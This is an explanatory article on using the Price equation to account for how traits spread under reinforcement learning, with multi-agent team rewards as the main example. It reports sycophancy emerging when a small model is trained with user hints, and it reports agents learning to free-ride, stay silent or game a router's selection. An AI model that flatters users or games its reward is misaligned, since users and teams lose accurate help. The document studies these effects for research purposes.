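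The transmission term is zero if the trait can be measured from the text alone, because a given answer has the same score before and after the update. The term may be nonzero if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, because the same text may produce a different pattern once the weights have changed.

Soubki and colleagues call it "hitchhiking" when a trait that the reward doesn't target increases or decreases because it is more or less common in the answers that gain probability. They compare this to geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's experiment, in which he bred foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got spotted coats and floppy ears.

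Their experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) for training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The "group" in the name is the set of answers to one prompt. These answers never interact, so they don't form a team.

Soubki and colleagues' first test used an artificial policy small enough for exact calculation. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and it stored a separate number for each of the 8,192 combinations. Each combination had a hidden quality, which alone determined the chance of a reward. The researchers then gave some combinations a trait that had no effect on reward but was positively or negatively correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined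 when it was negative. The sum of the covariances matched the trait's rise or fall throughout.

### Why a close match is not a forecast

The match in the artificial test had to be exact, apart from rounding, because we calculated the probability ratios from the new probabilities, which already determine the change in cooperation. For example, suppose a single network cooperates 50% of the time before an update and 47.9% of the time after it. The probability ratio is 0.958 for cooperating and 1.042 for not cooperating. The covariance of these ratios with cooperation is −0.021, which equals the change in cooperation, 0.479 minus 0.500.

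The same holds for a language model, except that nobody can list all its possible answers, so the researchers sample answers from the older version and calculate each answer's probability under both versions. They then compare the resulting estimate with a direct measurement on fresh answers to check whether the samples are large enough and the probabilities correct. In the artificial test, estimates from at least 64 samples per update ended within 0.0052 of the true change, while smaller samples missed by as much as 0.0244. Soubki and colleagues say their method is a form of accounting, and that a forecast would also need a model of how the probabilities and traits will change.

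In their test on a real language model, they studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as the user's own guess, except in control runs, which had no hints. The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, which differed only in their random seeds.

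To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 questions, giving each with two different wrong hints in turn. They recorded how much more often the model picked a wrong option when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended another wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always follows them scores 1.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
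|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

In every condition, the summed covariances ended within 0.016 of the directly measured change, averaged over the three runs. That is close agreement for a real model, where sampling error could have made the gap larger. But it doesn't explain why two runs at 75% became sycophantic and the third did not, because the equation fits either outcome equally well.

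The reward probably explains the overall pattern. With four options, a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets 25% of answers right by guessing. Copying the hint gets it 50%, 75% or 90% when the hints are right that often, but does no better than guessing at 25% and worse at 10%. If so, copying earned reward directly whenever the hint was right, rather than just accompanying a trait that did, like a fox's floppy ears. The trait in the artificial test never earned reward directly. The covariance is positive in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Finding out which kind of trait we have would require an intervention, such as changing how often the hints are right, as Soubki and colleagues did.

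### Selection and transmission inside a network

The other experiments tracked features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it trained on school-level word problems. Each feature is a pattern of activity that a sparse autoencoder picks out from one layer of the network. From 32,768 features, the researchers chose fifteen: the five most strongly associated with correct answers before training, the five most strongly associated with wrong ones, and five controls with almost no relation to correctness. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the same text always produced the same feature activity and the transmission term was zero by design.

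Over 20 updates in each of three runs, the estimated changes in the ten non-control features correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. The slope of the line relating them was 1.02, so the estimates were about the right size as well as in the right direction. Because the estimates also use the model from after each update, these figures again measure how well the method accounts for changes after they happen.

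In this experiment, features that went with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers generally became less active, a result that was not guaranteed. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, although the model kept getting better at the problems after that. A correlation measured before training therefore gave some indication of whether a feature would become more or less active, but not of how much it would change or for how long.

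Even that indication can fail when the transmission term can vary. In another experiment, the researchers trained every layer, so the same text could produce different feature activity after an update. One feature that had been associated with correct answers became less active over the first three updates in all three runs. The selection term was about +0.10, consistent with the feature's initial correlation with reward, but the transmission term was about −0.15 because the network's response to the same text had changed. From the total alone, we would have concluded that training selected against the feature.

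Those estimates depended mostly on a few answers, because the two versions of the model, three updates apart, assigned very different probabilities to whole answers. The 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore checked the result without using probability ratios. They sampled fresh answers from both versions of the model and scored all of them with the older network. The difference between the two average scores is the selection term. They then rescored the newer model's answers with the newer network. The difference between the two networks' scores for those answers is the transmission term. Both terms kept their signs in all three runs.

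The Price equation gives more than a simple before-and-after comparison when a trait can change for a given answer. If the trait can't change, measuring it before and after an update gives the whole selection term, with no need for a covariance. Otherwise, selection and transmission can pull in opposite directions, and the total change doesn't show how much each contributed. The transmission term averaged 55% of the size of the observed change across the five features that had been associated with correct answers, but only 2% across the five that had been associated with wrong answers.

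Selection between teams can oppose selection within them in the same way, but Soubki and colleagues apply the equation at one level, to a model that answers alone. With several agents in an episode, we could calculate a probability ratio for each agent's actions or for the whole team's, and we would have to choose which ratio to count as fitness.

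## How would the accounting be done on a multi-agent training run?

Before calculating anything, we have to decide what the members of the population are, which trait to measure, which members form a group, and what counts as fitness. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates these choices with one of Price's own examples, in which a shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. Each apple is a member, and quality is the trait. An apple's share of the stock becomes its share of the basket, which is zero if the shopper leaves it behind. Every apple in the basket traces back to exactly one apple in the stock, and the equation requires a link of this kind between any two populations it compares.

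### Members, traits and teams

In population-based training, the members are the networks, and the program's record of what it copied links parents to offspring. With a single shared policy, we can treat possible behaviour as the population, as Soubki and colleagues did with a language model's answers. Each member is then what one agent observed and did in one possible rollout. Its share is the probability of that rollout divided by the number of agents in it. An update changes the members' shares but not the list of members.

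The trait is a score for each member, such as the fraction of its turns on which it cooperated. If we score it from the record alone, the transmission term is zero, as it was for traits scored from a model's text. In population-based training, a network's cooperation rate can change while it learns or when the program alters a copy, so the transmission term may not be zero. For a trait that is a category, such as which of five strategies an agent plays, Mann derives a version of the equation that tracks the share of each category instead of an average. We can't score each agent relative to its teammates, for instance by how much more it contributed than the team's average, because every team would then have an average of zero and the between-group component would always be zero.

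The group should be the set of agents whose rewards depend on one another, which is normally the team in one episode. A batch of rollouts is not a group in this sense. If two teams play against each other, each team's rewards also depend on the other team, and we can add the match as a third level.

### Counting copies

Fitness is easy to define in population-based training. It is the number of copies of a network in the next round, counting the original if it survives. Suppose the program replaces the lowest-scoring of our eight agents with a copy of the highest-scoring one. The cooperator in team B, with 1.75 points, has a fitness of 0. The non-cooperator in team A, with 4.25, has a fitness of 2, and the other six each have a fitness of 1. The cooperators' share falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The between-group component of this change is +0.063, and the within-group component is −0.188.

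When we copied agents in proportion to their payoffs, the components were +0.042 and −0.063. With the same payoffs, the new rule triples the within-group component but raises the between-group component by only half. We would miss this difference if we measured fitness by payoffs instead of by number of copies.

### Three candidates for fitness under a shared policy

Now suppose four agents share one policy that cooperates with probability 0.5. They play the pot game once, choosing at the same time and without seeing anything that distinguishes them. Teams A and B are then two of the rollouts this policy can produce. With the step size used below, one update lowers the cooperation rate to 0.479 under individual reward and raises it to 0.542 under shared reward, which gives each agent its team's average payoff.

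The most literal measure of fitness is the probability ratio of the whole rollout. Under individual reward, the ratio is 0.917 for a rollout with three cooperators, like team A's, and 1.083 for a rollout with one, like team B's. All four agents in a rollout have the same ratio, so fitness can't covary with anything inside a team. The within-group component is therefore zero under every reward scheme, including one that rewards agents only for beating their teammates, and all selection would appear to be between teams in any run.

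We could instead use the ratio of the agent's own action. Under individual reward, this is 0.958 for cooperating and 1.042 for not cooperating, in every team. Because the ratio depends only on what the agent did, the change divides between the levels in the same proportion as the variance of the trait. With independent choices in teams of four, a quarter of the variance lies between teams on average, so a quarter of the change does too. The between-group component always has the same sign as the total, so under individual reward it is negative, even though the more cooperative team earned more.

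The remaining candidate is the agent's advantage multiplied by the update's step size. The advantage is calculated from the reward, so it can differ between teams, within them, or both.

| What counts as fitness | Individual reward, between | Individual reward, within | Shared reward, between | Shared reward, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the whole rollout | −0.021 | 0 | +0.042 | 0 |
| Ratio of the agent's own action | −0.005 | −0.016 | +0.010 | +0.031 |
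| Agent's advantage × step size | +0.042 | −0.063 | +0.042 | 0 |

For each reward scheme, the two components add up to the same total in every row, apart from rounding. Only the advantage shows that individual reward penalises cooperators relative to their teammates and shared reward doesn't. But the algorithm computes the advantage before the update, whereas fitness is supposed to be growth that occurred. To use the advantage as fitness, we need a reason to think that it matches that growth.

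### Why advantage can stand in for growth

The reason is a link between reinforcement learning and the replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory. In that model, each strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population average.

Take a tabular policy, which stores a separate number *θ*(*a*) for each action *a* and makes the action's probability *π*(*a*) proportional to e^*θ*(*a*). A natural-gradient step is an update that measures its own size by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how much it changes the stored numbers. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, use the known result that such a step simply adds a multiple of *A*(*a*) to *θ*(*a*). Here *A*(*a*) is the action's advantage averaged over everything the other agents might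 do. In a one-shot game the multiple is the step size *η*, so the new probability is

*π*′(*a*) = *π*(*a*) e^(*η* *A*(*a*)) / *C*

where *C* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fox and colleagues give each agent its own table. If all agents share one, the algorithm averages their updates, and in a game where every position is alike those updates have the same expected value, so the formula still holds.

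Dividing by *π*(*a*) gives the fitness of the action, *w*(*a*) = e^(*η* *A*(*a*)) / *C*. For a small step, e^(*η* *A*) is close to 1 + *η* *A*, and *C* is close to 1 because advantages average to zero. Therefore

*w*(*a*) ≈ 1 + *η* *A*(*a*), and Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ≈ *η* Cov(*A*, *z*)

This still gives every cooperator the same fitness, as the own-action ratio did. The split becomes informative when we replace *A*(*a*) with *A*ᵢ, the advantage that agent *i* had in its particular rollout, which also reflects what its teammates happened to do. The replacement leaves the total covariance alone, since the trait depends only on the agent's own action and *A*ᵢ averages out to *A*(*a*) over all the rollouts where the agent took that action. But *A*ᵢ varies from team to team, so we can apply the two-level equation:

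Δ*z̄* ≈ *η* Cov(*Ā*, *Z*) + *η* E[Cov(*A*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ within each team)]

where *Ā* is a team's average advantage and *Z* its average trait. Strictly, the two terms locate the differences in reward that drove the update, and not the growth itself. A cooperator in team A and a cooperator in team B took the same action, which became less likely by the same factor for both.

A step size of 1/3 reproduces the components we found for the eight agents, +0.042 and −0.063, because the copying rule divided each payoff by the average of 3, and the result equals 1 plus a third of the payoff's difference from 3. The formula is very accurate at this step size. It predicts that cooperation falls by 0.02083, and the exact fall is 0.02082. With a step size of 10, it predicts a fall of 0.625, which is impossible because cooperation starts at 0.5. The exact fall is 0.424.

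### Where the replicator picture stops holding

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derives replicator equations from a different starting point. In its model, two agents learn separately, each keeping a running memory of what every action has earned and favouring the actions that earned more. The derivation assumes that learning is very slow compared with play, so each agent's action probabilities stay nearly constant while the other gathers experience. If memories fade, the equations gain an extra term that pulls the probabilities back towards equality, so a rare action can become more common without earning any reward. An entropy bonus, which many developers add to the reward to keep a policy varied, has the same effect. In either case, part of the change in a trait has nothing to do with reward, and a calculation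 based on advantages will leave it out.

Most training doesn't use natural-gradient steps. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the replicator equation with the ordinary policy gradient and finds that the ordinary gradient multiplies each action's advantage by the action's own probability, so the policy learns slowly about rare actions. With two actions, the direction of change is the same but the speed is 2*p*(1 − *p*) times that of the replicator step, where *p* is the probability of cooperating. That is half the speed at *p* = 0.5 and less than a tenth at *p* = 0.05. With three actions, even the direction can differ. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and the advantages are +1, +0.5 and −2.17, the replicator equation makes the second action more common, but the ordinary gradient makes it rarer despite its positive advantage. The paper proposes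 an algorithm that drops the extra factor, partly because agents trained with it adapt faster when their opponents change.

A neural network causes a more serious problem than a table does, because it generalises. In a table, each situation has its own numbers, and experience in one leaves the others untouched. In a network, the same weights serve every situation. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the general rule for the growth of one rollout's log-probability:

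rate of growth of log *π*(rollout *i*) = *η* Σⱼ *A*ⱼ ⟨*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ⟩

The sum runs over every rollout *j* in the batch. The vector *g*ᵢ is the change in weights that would raise the probability of rollout *i* fastest, and the product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ⟩ is large when a change that makes *j* more likely also makes *i* more likely. A rollout's growth therefore depends on the advantages of all rollouts in the batch, each weighted by its similarity to that rollout.

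Suppose that in half of all episodes each contribution adds 8 points to the pot instead of 3. A cooperator then gets 2 of them back and gains 1 point overall, whereas in the usual game it loses 0.25. A table that distinguishes the two games raises cooperation by 0.083 in the generous game and lowers it by 0.021 in the usual one. A network that treats the games alike raises it by 0.031 in both. Cooperation therefore spreads in the usual game even though cooperators lose points there, and no covariance calculated from that game's advantages can account for the increase. The average over both games is still correct, but only because the agents started with the same cooperation rate in each.

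The same mechanism can make good behaviour rarer. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that if all the rollouts in a batch are similar enough and the failures dominate the update, every rollout loses probability, including the successes. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) documents a milder form in language models trained with GRPO, where correct answers gain almost no probability or lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that the effect in tool-using agents grows as wrong responses become more similar to correct ones. Teams could be especially prone to this because teammates in one episode often see nearly the same things, so a free-rider's record may be very similar to a cooperator's.

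A test on a real model suggests that these departures are large. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are. Entropy is the average of minus the log-probability, so we can treat minus the log-probability as a trait and predict the change in entropy from the covariance between that trait and advantage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in five configurations and found that the covariance, in both its ordinary-gradient and natural-gradient forms, generally had only a weak rank correlation with the measured change. They suspect the mismatch comes from the optimiser, a variant of Adam called AdamW, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps. They did not test that explanation, and generalisation might account for some of the mismatch. We shouldn't trust a split based on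 advantages until we have compared its total with the measured change.

### What to log

For each update, the accounting needs:

- the policy's weights before and after;
- the team, position and starting situation of every agent;
- every observation and action, with the action's log-probability under the policy that chose it;
- each agent's reward, and the advantage that the algorithm actually used;
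- each agent's trait score.

The accounting has to use the same advantages as the training run, because the choice of baseline can change the answer and raw rewards don't show its effect. Suppose we keep individual rewards in the pot game but subtract the average payoff of the agent's own team instead of the average over all teams. Each team's advantages then add up to zero, so the between-group component vanishes, leaving only the within-team component of −0.063. The change in the result reflects a real change in training, since an agent's own contribution raises the average that the algorithm subtracts from its payoff. Training therefore discourages cooperation three times as fast as it does with the all-team average.

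The measurements should come from rollouts that were not used in the update, as Soubki and colleagues did. An update favours whatever did well in its own batch, including by luck, so measuring on that batch would exaggerate the covariance.

### Estimating the two components

We estimate both components from the logged rollouts, using the same covariances as for the eight agents. When fitness is a count of copies or a ratio, we divide both components by the overall average fitness. When fitness is the advantage, we multiply them by the step size. In the covariances, we divide sums by the number of teams and the number of agents, rather than by one fewer as statisticians often do, so that the components add up exactly to the total covariance. For error bars, we resample whole teams instead of single agents because teammates' rewards are not independent.

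Small teams inflate the variance between groups. If every agent cooperates with a probability of 0.5, some teams of four will have three cooperators and others will have one, even though no team was designed to be more cooperative. On average, chance alone puts 1/*n* of the total variance between teams of *n* agents, which is a quarter for teams of four and a twentieth for teams of twenty. The original teams A and B have a between-team variance of 0.0625, exactly what chance would give on average.

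Whether to correct for this depends on the question. The chance differences affected the rewards and the update responded to them, so they belong in an account of that update. But if we want to know whether some teams are lastingly more cooperative, perhaps because they run on different networks, we should subtract what chance contributes. We can estimate this by calculating the variance inside teams with a divisor of *n* − 1, then dividing the result by *n*. The same correction works for the covariance.

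### Long episodes

Probability ratios become less reliable as episodes get longer, because the ratio for a rollout is the product of the ratios for all its actions. Suppose each action's ratio is independently equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05. If four agents act 500 times each, 10,000 logged rollouts carry about as much information as 68 equally weighted ones. If the ratio includes only one agent's 500 actions, they carry about as much as 2,900. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that the full ratio can span several orders of magnitude in long agentic tasks.

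Weighting rollouts by only an agent's own actions reduces the noise, but it measures what happens when that agent adopts the new policy and its teammates keep the old one. In a one-shot game, this makes no difference to the agent's own behaviour. Over many steps, the agent responds to what its teammates did earlier, so the covariance misses how their change in policy would affect its behaviour. Many algorithms go further and weight each action separately, without correcting for how the new policy would change the history before it. For a single agent, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated reward, and the bound grows with the square of the episode's length.

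One partial remedy is to multiply fewer ratios. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the product of the ratios up to a given step is enough to correct that step's term, with less variance than the full product. Likewise, if we can score a trait by step 20 of an episode, we can ignore the ratios after that. Another partial remedy is to compare versions of the policy that are only one update apart. When two versions are close, the full ratio is roughly 1 plus the sum of each action ratio's deviation from 1, an approximation that *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) uses for single models. In a team, that sum separates by agent, so we can estimate how much of a change in one agent's behaviour came from its own altered choices and how much from responding to its teammates' altered choices.

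### Checking the result

The total should match the change in the average trait between the old policy and the new one, measured by running fresh episodes with the new policy. With whole-rollout ratios, a gap beyond sampling error means there were too few rollouts or the probabilities were recorded wrongly. With advantages, the gap also includes the effects of generalisation, the optimiser and the step size. This gap is best reported as a separate figure. If it is larger than either component, the split does little to explain why the trait changed. A further check is to plot the logarithm of each action's own probability ratio against the action's average advantage in a given situation. Under a replicator step, the points for one situation lie on a straight line whose slope is the step size.

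The last safeguard is to reshuffle the agents among teams. In the simplest version, we keep every agent's recorded trait and payoff and reassign only the team labels at random. Across the 35 ways to divide our eight agents into two teams of four, the between-group component averages −0.003, and the real teams' +0.042 is the highest value. So payoff and cooperation did cluster by team. This clustering doesn't show that the teams caused anything, because able agents may have ended up together. Distinguishing a team effect from that kind of sorting also requires a regression on group averages.

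If the agents have different networks, we can also put them in new teams and let them play again, which changes their payoffs as well as their labels. In the pot game, random teams give an average between-group component of +0.024 and a within-group component of −0.071. The original teams had a between-group component of +0.042, so about 0.018 of it came from how the agents were sorted. A developer who reshuffled teams before every episode would lose that part.

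## What does a shared team reward select for?

If every member of a team receives the same score, the covariance of score and cooperation within the team is zero, however the members behave. Rewards can then change the average trait only through differences between teams. In the running example, this alone turns a fall in cooperation into a rise. A designer can also score the same play by other rules, but the effects of some rules on the within-team and between-team components are hard to guess from the rules' names.

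### Four ways to score the same eight agents

The eight agents stay in their original teams, with three cooperators in team A and one in team B. Fitness is again the advantage times a step size of 1/3, so only the rewards differ from row to row.

| Reward | Between-group component | Within-group component | Total change in cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | +0.042 | −0.063 | −0.021 |
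| Shared average reward | +0.042 | 0 | +0.042 |
| Difference reward | +0.042 | +0.125 | +0.167 |
| Individual reward minus the team's own average | 0 | −0.063 | −0.063 |

The first row is the same as in the earlier result. Under shared average reward, everyone in team A receives 3.5 and everyone in team B receives 2.5. These team averages are the same as under individual reward, so the between-group covariance is still 0.125. Dividing it by the overall average reward of 3 gives 0.042.

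A difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had without the agent's contribution. If the score is the team's total payoff, a cooperator gives up 1 point to add 3 to the pot, so cooperators receive 2 and non-cooperators receive 0. The team averages are 1.5 and 0.5, again half a point either side of the overall average, so the between-group component stays at 0.042. Inside each team, the reward is twice the trait, so its covariance with the trait is twice the trait's variance, or 2 × 0.1875 = 0.375. A third of that gives a within-group component of 0.125.

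The last row uses the own-team baseline. Subtracting 3.5 from each payoff in team A and 2.5 from each payoff in team B brings both teams' average payoffs to zero but leaves the covariance within each team at −0.1875, a third of which is −0.063.

Shared reward reinforces a free rider in a winning team along with its teammates. The non-cooperator in team A has an advantage of +0.5, the same as its three cooperating teammates, while the lone cooperator in team B has −0.5. Cooperation still spreads because three of the four cooperators were in the better team. Averaged over both teams, cooperating has an advantage of +0.25 and not cooperating has −0.25. Unlike individual reward, shared reward therefore doesn't favor free-riding in this game. But because it gives every member of a team the same advantage, it selects against free-riding only when free riders are more common in losing teams.

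A positive within-group component can favour the team, as it does under the difference reward. Three quarters of the change in that row comes from cooperators outscoring their own teammates, and the cooperation that spreads as a result raises the team's total. A large within-group component therefore does not always mean that training is selecting for selfishness.

The difference reward's +0.167 is four times the shared reward's figure only because we measured the team's total instead of its average, so it doesn't show that difference rewards are four times as effective. A shared reward equal to the total (14 for everyone in team A, 10 for everyone in team B) also gives +0.167, all of it between groups. A difference reward subtracts from the team's score an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent itself did. Subtracting any such amount leaves the expected update unchanged, but here it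 also removes noise and moves the change into the within-group component.

### When the baseline turns teammates into rivals

The last row rewards agents for beating their own team. Few designers would do this deliberately, but *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can do it by accident. GRPO's baseline, the average reward of a set of answers to one prompt, is harmless as long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer. But many developers now also reward answers for differing from the others in the set, to stop a model from giving everyone the same reply. Each answer's reward then depends on the others, which makes the set a team in our sense.

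Gao and colleagues prove that the expected update credits each answer with

own reward + *α* × effect on the others' rewards

where *α* depends on the baseline. Maximising the set's total reward requires *α* = 1. A baseline from outside the set gives *α* = 0, so the effect on others drops out. GRPO with *K* answers gives *α* = −1/(*K* − 1), which penalises an answer for raising the rewards of the others.

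The same formula relates the rows of our table. Cooperating changes an agent's own payoff by −0.25 and its three teammates' payoffs by +2.25 in total. The credit for cooperating is therefore +2 when *α* = 1, −0.25 when *α* = 0, and −1 when *α* = −1/3. Multiplying the first two credits by the trait's variance of 0.25 and the step size of 1/3 gives +0.167 and −0.021, the totals for difference reward and individual reward. The third becomes −0.083, which shrinks by a quarter to −0.063 because the average we subtracted includes the agent's own payoff.

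When a bonus compares answers in pairs, GRPO keeps none of its intended weight with two answers per prompt, a third with four and three sevenths with eight. The share stays below one half however many answers are sampled. Gao and colleagues tested the two-answer case by training a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with *K* times the change it makes to the set's average reward, a kind of difference reward. Training with Team-GRPO cut the error to 0.08.

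Subtracting the team's own average does even more damage if the reward is fully shared, because every member's advantage is then zero and the reward gives no training signal, so the baseline has to come from other teams.

### The credit assignment problem

Even with a sound baseline, a shared score says little about any one agent. Suppose a team's score is the sum of *N* independent contributions, each with standard deviation *σ*. The covariance of one agent's contribution with the score is *σ*², because the other contributions are unrelated to it. The standard deviation of the score is *σ*√*N*. The correlation between the agent's contribution and the team's score is therefore

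*σ*² / (*σ* × *σ*√*N*) = 1/√*N*

The correlation between an agent's trait and the team average is 1/√*N*, which is 0.5 in a team of four and 0.1 in a team of a hundred. Our eight agents match the value for a team of four exactly. Their covariance of 0.125, divided by standard deviations of 0.5 for the trait and 0.5 for the team average, is 0.5. The square of the correlation, 1/*N*, is also the share of the trait's variance that falls between teams by chance. Detecting an agent's effect at about two standard errors would take roughly 4*N* episodes, which is 16 for a team of four and 400 for a team of a hundred. A difference reward avoids this weakening with team size in the pot game, where its correlation with cooperation is 1 at any team size.

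Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. When mild, it only slows learning, but in a worse form one agent does all the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the "lazy agent" problem and attributed it to agents seeing only part of their environment. It can easily happen once one agent plays well. A second agent's clumsy early attempts then mostly get in the first agent's way and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to do nothing.

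The older remedies all try to recover an individual signal from the team's score. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards in 2001, but computing them requires knowing what the team would have scored without the agent, which usually means rerunning or modelling the episode. Jakob Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual baseline of 2018 uses a second network to estimate the team's return for each action the agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay fixed. The algorithm averages those estimates, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action, and subtracts the average from the estimate for the action it took.

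Value decomposition instead learns to divide the team's expected return among its members. Sunehag and colleagues' network represents the team's value as the sum of its agents' individual values. A later method, QMIX, allows any formula in which the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises. As *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains, these methods assume that the action that looks best to each agent separately is also part of the best joint action. That assumption fails if one agent's best action depends on what its teammate chooses at the same moment. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) adds that the agents must be fully cooperative and that the designer needs access to their learning algorithms and a separate training phase.

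### One advantage for the whole team

Some recent methods for training teams of language models use none of these remedies. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains four copies of a small model that work at the same time and can message one another. Eight independent teams attempt each problem. A team's reward is 1 if any member reaches the right answer, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text the team generated, and 0 otherwise. The method subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each team's reward and divides by their standard deviation. Every token written by any member of a team receives the resulting value, so the within-group component is zero by construction.

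One of their tasks resembles the pot game. Each of four agents holds a private number, and the team must list all the numbers in order. After 200 updates, teams with shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. Teams whose agents each earned reward only for submitting a correct list themselves succeeded 13% of the time, and teams trained to imitate successful teams reached 35%.

With individual reward, more and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many ended up never sending them. This is unsurprising given the within-team accounting. If three agents send their numbers and one doesn't, only the silent agent can complete the list, so silence is correlated with success within that team.

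Under shared reward, a team with one silent member can still win, and training then reinforces the silence too. A team with two or more silent members fails. Even so, about 80% of the teams ended up with every agent broadcasting its number exactly once. Early in training, teams that did this succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed through direct messages, on the same problem and with the same policy. Shared reward can select for broadcasting through this difference in success between teams.

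Agents trained with either reward did about equally well on another task, in which they searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Any agent could find the exit alone, so it gave up little by telling the others which rooms were empty, and their reports helped it in return. Individual reward does harm when helping the team conflicts with helping oneself, and in this task the two mostly didn't conflict. These results come from two tasks and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not replicate, but the gap between 93% and 13% is large and the messages show how it arose.

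*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a 120-billion-parameter model. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same network. The reward is the whole organisation's total, which in most environments is compared across 16 attempts at the same task. Every agent receives the same advantage. Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

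With nine equal contributors, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's score would be only a third. Large batches can average out much of that noise, and Zarov and colleagues used at least 200 groups of attempts per update. They also cite earlier work, outside language models, in which ordinary training on the team reward matched methods built for credit assignment. Their own results show that a single shared advantage can be enough, but they don't show that individual credit would do worse. Teamwork also doesn't explain all of the gain, because a single agent closed about four fifths of its gap with the organisation when given the same number of tokens. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that also directs other agents, were more cautious. According to Zarov and colleagues, they froze the subordinate agents and trained only the one giving orders, because they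 could not tell which agents to credit.

### What the score is compared with

Dividing by the standard deviation, as Jha and colleagues do, removes the difference between scoring teams by their average and by their total. With our two teams, both methods give +1 for team A and −1 for team B. But the division also makes the strength of selection depend on how the other teams did. If seven of eight teams succeed with equal rewards, the failing team's advantage is −2.65 and each successful team's is +0.38. If all eight succeed, their rewards differ only by the penalty for generated text, and the division magnifies that small difference until training favours teams that write less as strongly as it favoured correct teams when one failed.

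When team members have different roles, a shared reward can also make an agent's actions look good simply because of when it was called. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, but 80% of those involving one agent do. That agent's actions will look good when measured against the overall average. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that such mismatches can make updates very large and unstable. It keeps the shared reward but compares each agent only with the attempts in which that agent was active. Compared with plain GRPO, this improved average accuracy by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search.

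With separate baselines, agents that receive the same reward can have different advantages. In the example, the regular agent's advantage is +1 after a success and −1 after a failure, while the occasional agent's is +0.5 and −2. The within-group component can therefore be nonzero in a single batch even though all agents received the same reward.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) points out that GRPO's comparison is fair only if all the answers respond to the same prompt. An agent's prompt includes what its teammates have already said, so after the first turn, two attempts at the same task have different histories. A tester who receives bad code will look worse than one who receives good code. The remedy is to sample several candidate replies from the same history at each turn and compare them with one another.

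### Bringing individual credit back

Other methods restore differences in credit between teammates. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) compares the team's result with what the team would have achieved without an agent's current move, so a reviewer whose short comment lets a programmer fix a failing test gets credit for the fix. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives credit directly to the words that make up each statement in a message, since one message can mix useful facts with repetition.

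Individual credit can also go wrong if it measures the wrong thing. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes two agents that each answer a question, and a router that uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time and the second's 20%. If both answers are right, removing the first agent would change nothing, so its contribution is zero. A rule that gives the team's reward to whichever agent the router picks would still give the first agent 0.8 on average. If the first agent is wrong and the second is right, the first agent's contribution is −0.8, because the team would do better without it, but the rule gives it 0. In both cases the first agent's reward is 0.8 higher than its contribution, so agents trained this way learn to get picked whether or not that helps the team.

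*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) lowers an agent's reward when it exerts effort, which restores the incentive to free-ride. It offsets that incentive with a bonus for cooperation and a penalty on everyone if the task fails. The penalty is the same for all members, so it creates reward differences only between teams, while the effort deduction creates them within teams. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, contributing is every agent's best choice once all these terms are in place.

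### Lazy partners in conversation

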